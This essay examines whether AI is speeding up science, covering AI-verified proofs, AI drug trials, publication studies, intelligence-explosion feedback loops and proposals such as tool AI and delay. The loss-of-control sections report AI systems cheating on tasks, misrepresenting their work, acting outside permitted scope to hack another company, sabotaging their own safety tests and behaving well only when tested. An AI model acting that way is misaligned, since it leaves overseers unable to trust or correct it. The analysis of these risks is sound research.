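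OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. With 372 groups of results released, the success rate is about 9%, before any further withdrawals. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can reproduce them with the model, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

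Two more of the Clay Institute's problems followed within weeks. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists assessed the result at OpenAI's request and accepted it in November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof covers only half the problem, and the other half, the mass gap, is still open.

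On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled it by the next day. They used two tools to confirm that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute still requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before it will consider a prize.

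| Claim | What software has checked | What outsiders have confirmed | What remains unchecked or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluid can break down under an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The whole theorem | Mathematicians believe it is correct | Whether each step of the written proof is right |
| Results on 372 problems (OpenAI, October) | Many of the proofs | Little so far | About half lacked full verification at release |
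| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | The whole theorem | Five physicists accept it | The unpublished written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | The whole theorem | Lean specialists certify the statement and the proof | Why the hypothesis is true, in terms people can follow |
| A fluid can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Not everything, because a numerical certificate is missing | Nothing | The whole claim |

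The last claim would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but nobody outside the team had checked it when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand his own proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians hoped a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere, and they will have to extract those ideas from the code. The proof has no immediate practical use. The physicist Edward Witten expects the Yang–Mills proof to change little in physics. He thinks the work could have been finished by the 1990s if ten people had been as capable as Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s. If he is right, AI supplied scarce expert labour to carry out a known approach. This is good evidence that AI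 can bring proofs forward by years or decades, but weak evidence that it finds things people never would have.

### Proteins, drugs and a disputed enzyme

AlphaFold succeeded in biology partly because its predictions were unusually easy to check. In 2020 its second version won a contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Researchers have no similar set of known answers for checking predictions about whether blocking a protein will help a patient. DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins by 2022, and its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

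Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates and does not yet help much in choosing which disease mechanism to target.

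If AI raised the success rate in phase 1 trials from 50% to 88% and changed nothing else, companies would get about 1.75 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is one of the clearest tests of AI drug discovery so far, because AI helped find both its target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but groups this small leave wide uncertainty, and 12 weeks is short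 for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico says it took 18 months to go from a target to a drug candidate. The trial results came out more than four years after that.

Other programmes have had mixed results. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually precede approval. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Earlier that year, Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped its lead drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder when longer-term data did not confirm early signs of benefit. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

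Credit for a discovery can be as hard to establish as clinical benefit. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen responded that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Both accounts could be true if Claude added a step to work already well advanced. To estimate how much time Claude saved, an outsider would need to know what the group gave Claude, what Claude produced, and how close the group already was to the answer.

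### More papers without more progress

These are individual successes, and a few of them could occur even if science as a whole were slowing down. The largest study of AI's effect across fields is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, then applied it to 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels, on a scale that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

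Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, they mapped papers so that those with similar content sat close together. AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than other papers did. Scientists building on the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less than those building on the same non-AI paper.

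The threefold difference in output doesn't mean that AI triples a scientist's output, because scientists who take up new methods early may already have more money, larger teams or more ambition. The loss of breadth is small, and part of it could come from AI being useful only where plenty of data exist. That would still support the worry behind the study, since scientists who choose topics with plenty of data will tend to avoid new questions. Most of the papers predate AI agents, so the study describes a period when scientists used AI mainly to analyse data.

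Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "Could AI slow science?" (2025) that more papers could even be harmful. The number of papers has grown about 500-fold since 1900, while measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. If science is slow because researchers cannot absorb and test what others publish, AI that writes more papers would add to the backlog without speeding up progress.

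They give two further reasons. The first is that scientists who use machine learning often make mistakes that inflate their results. A common one is leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 review found that leakage had affected 294 papers in 17 fields. The second is that accurate prediction can keep scientists from abandoning a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the sun circled the earth kept improving their forecasts by adding more circles to their model, and a powerful AI might have helped them do it for longer.

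One could reply that this describes the models of 2025, not future systems that could find errors, run replications and propose better theories. The proofs of late 2026 partly support this reply, because Lean can eliminate logical errors from a proof of any length. They also support Kapoor and Narayanan, because mathematicians now have hundreds of results that they cannot read quickly enough. Better models make papers easier to produce and to check, so the balance depends on which improves faster. In a field without a tool like Lean, production could easily stay ahead of checking.

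In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, programmers do more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the releases, but there is little sign in the download figures that users noticed. Similarly, a scientist who uses AI to run three times as many analyses might publish somewhat more without changing other scientists' views.

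Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the quality of agents' research by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results contrast with those in mathematics, where a conjecture defines exactly what would count as success. In open-ended research, somebody has to judge which experiments matter and whether the evidence answers the question.

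### Signs of a real acceleration

Drug development offers a better measure of whether science has sped up than counts of papers, proofs or candidate drugs, which cannot settle the question, because regulators record when a drug enters trials and when they approve it. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. If Amodei's "compressed 21st century" has begun, that number should rise sharply and the time from identifying a drug target to approval should fall.

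Drug approvals are slow to reflect any effect of AI, because most drugs that reach patients in 2027 will have entered trials years before today's models existed. Phase 2 results would show a change sooner. If AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 60%, about two dozen completed trials would be enough to show the difference, provided companies reported failures as well as successes.

For basic research, the number of findings that other laboratories can repeat would be more informative than the number published, but it is slow to measure. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and, after eight years, had completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. Funders could pay independent laboratories to repeat a random sample of each year's new findings, drawn from papers that used AI and papers that did not. If AI users published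 three times as many papers and their findings could be repeated as often as those of other researchers, the case that AI accelerates science would be much stronger.

National productivity is the broadest measure of AI's effect on science, but it is also the one where the effect is hardest to detect. Suppose research causes half of the 0.8 percentage points of annual growth in total factor productivity, as Erdil and Barnett estimate. If AI doubled the contribution of research, annual growth would rise by 0.4 points. American productivity growth fell by more than that between 2024 and 2025. If unrelated events typically move annual growth by about one point, economists would need around 25 years of data to be confident that a rise of 0.4 points was real. A tenfold increase in the contribution of research would be obvious within a few years of new products reaching the market.

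## How faster science feeds AI capability growth and the risk of losing control

AI research could accelerate more than any other science, because a better way of training AI produces systems that can help find the next improvement. A better battery does little to speed up battery research. Physics, chemistry and engineering also affect AI research, because AI runs on chips and chips need electricity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chips, and more factories to make the chips.

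### Software, chips and factories

In the software loop, AI systems propose changes to the algorithms, training data and tools behind a model, test the changes, and build the best ones into the next model, which then continues the research. The loop requires no manufacturing, and its main delay is training a new flagship model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker.

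In the chip-technology loop, AI does the thinking that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). Better chips can run more AI engineers, which design still better chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but introducing a new manufacturing technology takes months. Printing as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year, judging by growth in Nvidia's AI chip revenue.

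In the chip-production loop, robots mine raw materials and build and run chip factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. Each new factory takes years to build, and the loop also needs more mines and power stations.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
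| Chip technology | Months to adopt a new process, about a year to replace the stock of chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | about 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The last column refers to effective computing power, which counts a doubling in software efficiency as equal to a doubling in the number of chips. Davidson and colleagues call all these numbers very rough, and the chances do not account for regulation or war. The trillionfold figure is especially uncertain. A factor of about 100,000 comes from comparing AI training with the much smaller amount of computation a human brain uses to learn, and the rest is a guess about how far software could improve beyond the brain.

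Acceleration is most likely in factories because copying is simpler than inventing. Doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many more they can build, but doubling the number of researchers may not yield twice as many ideas. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold expansion would take about 17 years. People would see the mines and factories being built, whereas a software loop could run inside a few existing data centres.

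Davidson and colleagues expect software to come first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies already have detailed records of how their own staff do it. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software quickly becomes about a thousand times as efficient, then progress slows and further gains have to wait for chips and factories.

### What a material for stacked chips would add

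Materials discoveries contribute to AI capability growth mostly through the chip-technology loop. According to Discovered Materials, the company that had language models search for heat-conducting insulators, AI chips use most of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance and, the company claims, cut the energy used per bit of data 10- to 100-fold. But the insulating layers in today's chips conduct heat badly, so a stack would get too hot. An insulator that conducts heat well could make stacking practical.

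The gain in computing power would be much smaller than 10- to 100-fold, because chips also use energy for calculations. If moving data takes 60% of the energy, making that part ten times as efficient would cut total energy use to 46% of its original level, so the same electricity would run about 2.2 times as many calculations. Making it a hundred times as efficient would raise this only to about 2.5 times. For a company short of electricity, a 2.2-fold gain would still equal about ten months of growth in computing power, at the early-2025 rate MacAskill and Moorhouse report for running AI models.

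This would be one improvement, and a loop needs a series of them. The extra computing power would have to help AI find another equally useful material. Engineers would then have to work out how to deposit it in thin films, adapt a factory and sell the chips before the next round could start. Davidson and colleagues note that basic materials science sometimes takes a very long time to affect chips, and they think chip design and better printing machines matter more. Many such materials could add up to a large gain over decades, but for the next few years, AI that discovers materials probably adds little to the risk of a runaway loop compared with AI that does AI research.

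### When the software loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Better software means more and better AI researchers, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson express the balance between these effects as a single number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles:

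capability = (cumulative research)^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the number of AI researchers those chips can run rises in proportion to capability. To double capability, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do the work:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

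When r is 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, as in Eth and Davidson's examples. Ten doublings make a thousandfold improvement, which Davidson and colleagues treat as roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

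| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | 0.72 | 3.5 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 2 years |
| 0.63 | 1.50 | nearly 10 years |

A loop that is slowing down can still move very fast at first, as the row for r = 0.8 shows. When r is above 1, the formula eventually fails. At r = 1.25, it predicts infinite capability in under eight months. This cannot happen, because r must fall as software approaches its physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

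### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The figures for computer vision and language models come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill estimated effort by counting published papers, which they admit is a poor measure. For example, language models use a technique inspired by work on computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

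The lowest row of the table comes from Karthik Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. This row matters most for the loop because the computing power a model needs determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Tadepalli argues that a runaway loop requires AI to take over more research tasks and also to run on less computing power. If AI learned every task but became no more efficient, the same chips would be spread across more tasks, with less computing power for each.

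To estimate how fast the range of tasks AI can do is growing, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This is more than fast enough for a runaway loop, so he thinks efficiency is the more likely obstacle. He ran 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs drawn at random, and the loop ran away in 49% of them, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

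### Whether experiments need more chips

All these estimates use data from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI point out that computing power for experiments and software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year. One would expect this if experiments drove much of the progress, though it could be a coincidence. They calculate that if thinking replaces experiments only as well as capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, with an elasticity of 0.7, a software loop on fixed hardware would stall before software became ten times as efficient. They consider a runaway software loop unlikely but concede that nobody has measured the elasticity well.

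Whitfill and Wu derive a general version of this result. Below an elasticity of 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, so progress could run away only if each advance made the next one much easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce runaway progress without AI, which seems very unlikely because ideas have become much harder to find in other fields.

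The need for experiments can prevent a runaway loop even if the elasticity is 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power. Under a standard economic model, thinking then contributes only the remaining third, so r must be divided by three when the supply of chips is fixed. The language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. In the earlier table, this lengthens the time for ten doublings from 3.5 months to nearly ten years. Assumptions about experiments therefore matter more than the differences between the historical estimates.

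People who expect a strong loop reasonably reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can also be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But some ideas might work only at full size, and then more efficient software would not help much, because developers would use the gains to train a better model on the same chips. Eth and Davidson originally estimated r at about 1 to 4, but lowered this to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware.

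Long training runs are probably a smaller obstacle. If software made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Data could also run short. AI can learn mathematics and programming by checking its own attempts, but in biology it may need slow measurements of real cells. Automated laboratories could supply those measurements, which is another way faster science might make AI more capable.

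Forecasters have to combine these uncertainties by judgement. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which reflects growth in computing power as well as better software. Companies will keep buying chips, so even if the software loop stalls, AI will probably keep improving at a pace set partly by chip production.

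### How much AI research AI does now

The most prominent recent warning about these loops is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. This holds only if r stays that high and no other bottleneck appears. That is a large assumption, because a fixed supply of chips lowers the same estimates considerably.

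The clearest measure of current automation is an index from Anthropic. Favaro and Wright, who compiled it, divided the company's AI research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check whether the index overstates what Claude can do.

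If the 26% of tasks that AI leads now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If staff moved to the remaining tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, it would go about 1.8 times as fast. AI's help with tasks it does not lead could raise these estimates, while waiting for experiments and checking AI's mistakes would lower them.

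According to Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues' work on the economics of self-improvement suggests that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Tests of individual skills also give mixed results. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, but GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

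The evidence supports taking a software explosion seriously but does not show that one has begun. The share of tasks AI can do is rising quickly. AI companies could reveal much more by publishing how their research speed changes when they add AI labour without adding chips.

### Why research agents may be hard to control

Loss of control requires AI systems that act against people's wishes and that people cannot stop. Fast progress alone does not cause this, but using AI for research makes it more likely, partly because a research agent is more valuable when it can work alone. An agent that must ask permission after each experiment can work only as fast as a person answers. Laboratories that want discoveries quickly will therefore let agents work for days or months, set their own intermediate goals, write and run code, and order supplies. In chemistry and biology, the agents will also need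 to operate robots. Each of these permissions may be reasonable, but together they give an agent many of the abilities it would need to pursue a goal other than the one it was given.

Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Research gives them many opportunities to do this, because developers often reward a measurable result, such as a higher score, when they want a true finding. A model that invents heat-conduction values to pass a materials test wastes a chemist's time, but the same behavior in a system that designs the next AI model could hide a safety problem.

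In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their permitted scope and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its cybersecurity evaluations had led to three real-world incidents.

Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up. Suppose AI systems run 1,000 experiments a week and staff have time to examine 20 closely. If an AI system has tampered with one experiment, the staff have a 2% chance of examining it. If the number of experiments grows tenfold and the staff does not, the chance falls to 0.2%. Staff could use other AI systems to flag suspicious results, but Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI is still unsolved and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

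Checking AI-produced research gets harder as people do less of the research themselves, because they lose the expertise to recognise mistakes. Mathematicians can accept a proof they do not understand if the proof-checking program Lean has verified it, but no comparable program can certify that a new training method will make a model honest. Without such a check, an AI system with unwanted aims might pass those aims on to its successors through training data or methods that look harmless to researchers.

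*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes how faster progress would leave less time for decisions. AI companies would face this shortage too. If progress became ten times as fast, a safety committee that now takes a month to investigate an incident would have to finish in three days to keep pace.

Under competition, anyone who stops to investigate risks falling behind. If software doubles in capability every month, a company that pauses for three months while a rival continues could end up with software one eighth as capable as its rival's. Governments face a similar problem, because a rival could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one. A pause could also delay treatments for people who are dying now, which is a more sympathetic reason to continue. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the industrial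 explosion, Binder argues that low growth would be an unstable choice for countries because of competition.

This argument explains why people would give AI systems more freedom better than it explains what the systems would do with it. An agent could run a laboratory for years without departing from its instructions. AI could also surpass people in mathematics or programming long before it could manage without them, which would give society time to learn from smaller failures. Chan and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that slow experiments might limit what even superhuman AI could achieve. So the risk depends heavily on whether developers can detect and correct unwanted aims in AI systems before handing over most of the research.

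### Whether AI can speed up alignment research too

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and AI could accelerate it along with other research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, with running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A developer that assigned 5% of one million such equivalents to alignment would have 50,000 working on it, while leading AI companies now employ only thousands of human researchers for all purposes.

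There is early evidence that this could work. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 paper, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, as a case in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts had. Weak-to-strong research studies how a less capable supervisor can train a more capable model, a problem people may one day face with AI that surpasses them. It suits AI unusually well because experimenters can hold back the correct answers and use them to score each attempt. But researchers have no correct answers to check against when the question is whether a model is hiding an aim, and a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

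Alignment research may speed up and still not speed up enough. Suppose that without AI's help, developers would need ten years to build a system too powerful for people to control and eight years to learn how to align it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the alignment methods are ready after 9.6 months and the dangerous system after 12, so the margin shrinks from two years to less than three months. If alignment research becomes only six times as fast, its methods take 16 months and are ready four months after the dangerous system.

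Developers could widen the margin of safety by giving alignment research a larger share of their AI researchers and computing power, but they would also have to trust the results. An AI system with unwanted aims could sabotage the tests it designs to expose those aims, and people might not notice if the sabotage were subtle. Developers could reduce this problem by starting early, with weaker systems whose work people can still check. This would let people find and correct some failures, though the same methods might not work on much more capable systems.

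## Whether narrower AI or a delay could keep the discoveries and lower the risk

People who want AI's discoveries but fear losing control of AI have two main proposals. One is to build systems that help with science but do not act on their own. The other is to hold back the most capable systems until safety research has caught up. The two could be combined. The main harm of waiting is that people die of diseases AI could have cured, and if narrower systems found some of those cures, fewer people would die during the delay.

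### AI that answers questions but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe one such system, which they call Scientist AI, in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). It could answer questions about any subject, but it would have no goals and no memory of earlier questions, and it could affect the world only through its answers.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then combines the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true:

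P(answer given data) = sum over all theories of P(answer given theory) × P(theory given data)

Suppose prototypes of the hypothetical battery electrolyte E-7 keep failing, and the cause is equally likely to be cracking or a reaction with the electrode. A scan after 100 charges would show cracks 90% of the time if cracking is the cause and 10% of the time if the reaction is. If the scan shows cracks, the probability that cracking is the cause rises from 50% to 90%. A test whose result is equally likely under either cause would not help the chemist tell them apart. Scientist AI could rank possible tests by how much it expects each to help distinguish the causes, but the chemist would decide which to run.

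Language models learn to imitate what people write, and developers then reward the answers people like, which can teach a model to please rather than inform. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in a paper as evidence that somebody made a claim, and would separately estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer by bringing its estimates closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it makes an agent better at exploiting flaws in its rewards. Their argument holds for an ideal calculation, which a neural network can only approximate, and developers would still have to check that the network had not picked up goals in training. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the design.

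In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre makes a broader case for "tool AI". Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely good at one problem but doesn't act on its own, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Aguirre would permit tools like these and put the strictest rules on systems that have all three traits.

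He would also cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than autonomy, but a fixed cap restricts developers less as software becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, developers can do nine times as much under the same cap after two years.

### What specialised systems have found without agents

Specialised systems have already produced much of AI's best science outside mathematics. AlphaFold and the GNoME crystal search are narrow models, and so were the tools behind most of the drugs now in trials. In "A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery" (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network identified halicin, a failed diabetes drug, which cured infections in mice. They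 also used the network to screen 107 million other molecules and tested 23 of the best in the laboratory, where eight killed bacteria or stopped their growth.

People chose the bacterium, made the training data and ran the experiments. A narrow model needs someone to turn a scientific problem into a prediction task. It also needs training data, which for AlphaFold came from decades of laboratory work on protein structures.

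In mathematics, by contrast, the leading results have shifted from specialised systems to general models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. General language models reached gold-medal standard a year later, and general models produced the large proofs of late 2026. On present evidence, a ban on general agents would probably slow mathematics more than it would slow the search for antibiotics.

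### What it would cost to keep people in charge

Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in a decade assumes an AI that invents methods and directs experiments. A question-answering system would leave much of that work to people. How much this would slow research depends on how long the experiments take.

In the earlier search for a stronger alloy, each of the twenty rounds needed two days in the laboratory, and an AI that made the decisions instantly cut the total from 140 days to 40. If a tool instead proposed each round's samples instantly and a person spent half a day checking them, the search would take 50 days, which would keep most of the time saved.

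The same half-day check would slow AI research far more. If a test of a new training method took an hour, an agent working alone could run tests 13 times as fast as one that waited twelve hours for approval after each. Keeping people in charge therefore slows medicine and materials research much less than the software loop, in which AI systems improve AI. This is a strong argument for narrower AI for anyone who wants cures without a runaway loop.

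The argument weakens when there are many projects. If each round of a search takes two and a half days and requires half a day of a supervisor's time, one person can supervise about five searches, so a thousand searches would need 200 supervisors. An agent could run them all if the laboratories existed. The supply of human attention would eventually limit the number of searches, though laboratory space might limit it first.

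### Turning a tool into an agent or a weapon

A system that only answers questions can become part of one that acts. A programmer could write software that asks it which step would best advance some goal, carries out that step, reports the result and asks again. Programmers had done this with language models within months of ChatGPT's release. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen predicted that a company that must wait for a person to approve each step would lose business to one that does not.

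Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before another company's agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. This could help a company that wants a guardrail, but it would not restrain someone who downloaded the question-answerer and left the guardrail out. Tool AI therefore needs control over who can run the most capable systems, as agents do.

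Some tools are also dangerous even if they don't act on their own. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues reversed one setting in a drug-design program so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the program generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent also takes skill and materials.

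In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used a model trained on genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. The team had excluded viruses that infect people and other animals from the training data, but another team could include them.

Narrower AI therefore reduces the risk of losing control more than it reduces the risk of misuse. To limit misuse, governments would still need measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders.

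### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

The other proposal is to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He leaves out future generations, whose interests dominated his earlier essay "Astronomical Waste". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die.

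His first model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

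A more general version allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and q₀ are the yearly risk of death and the quality of life before a successful launch, and m₁ and q₁ are the same quantities afterwards. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life of the same quality, the limit would fall to 33%. Nearly all of the willingness to risk a launch therefore comes from one medical discovery, a way to stop ageing.

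The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount future years at 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18, which lowers the limit to roughly 44%. Doubling the quality of life raises the limit to about 72%.

### How long to wait for safety research

Bostrom then supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. If p is the risk today and r the rate at which it falls, the delay that gives the highest life expectancy is:

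delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

When the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

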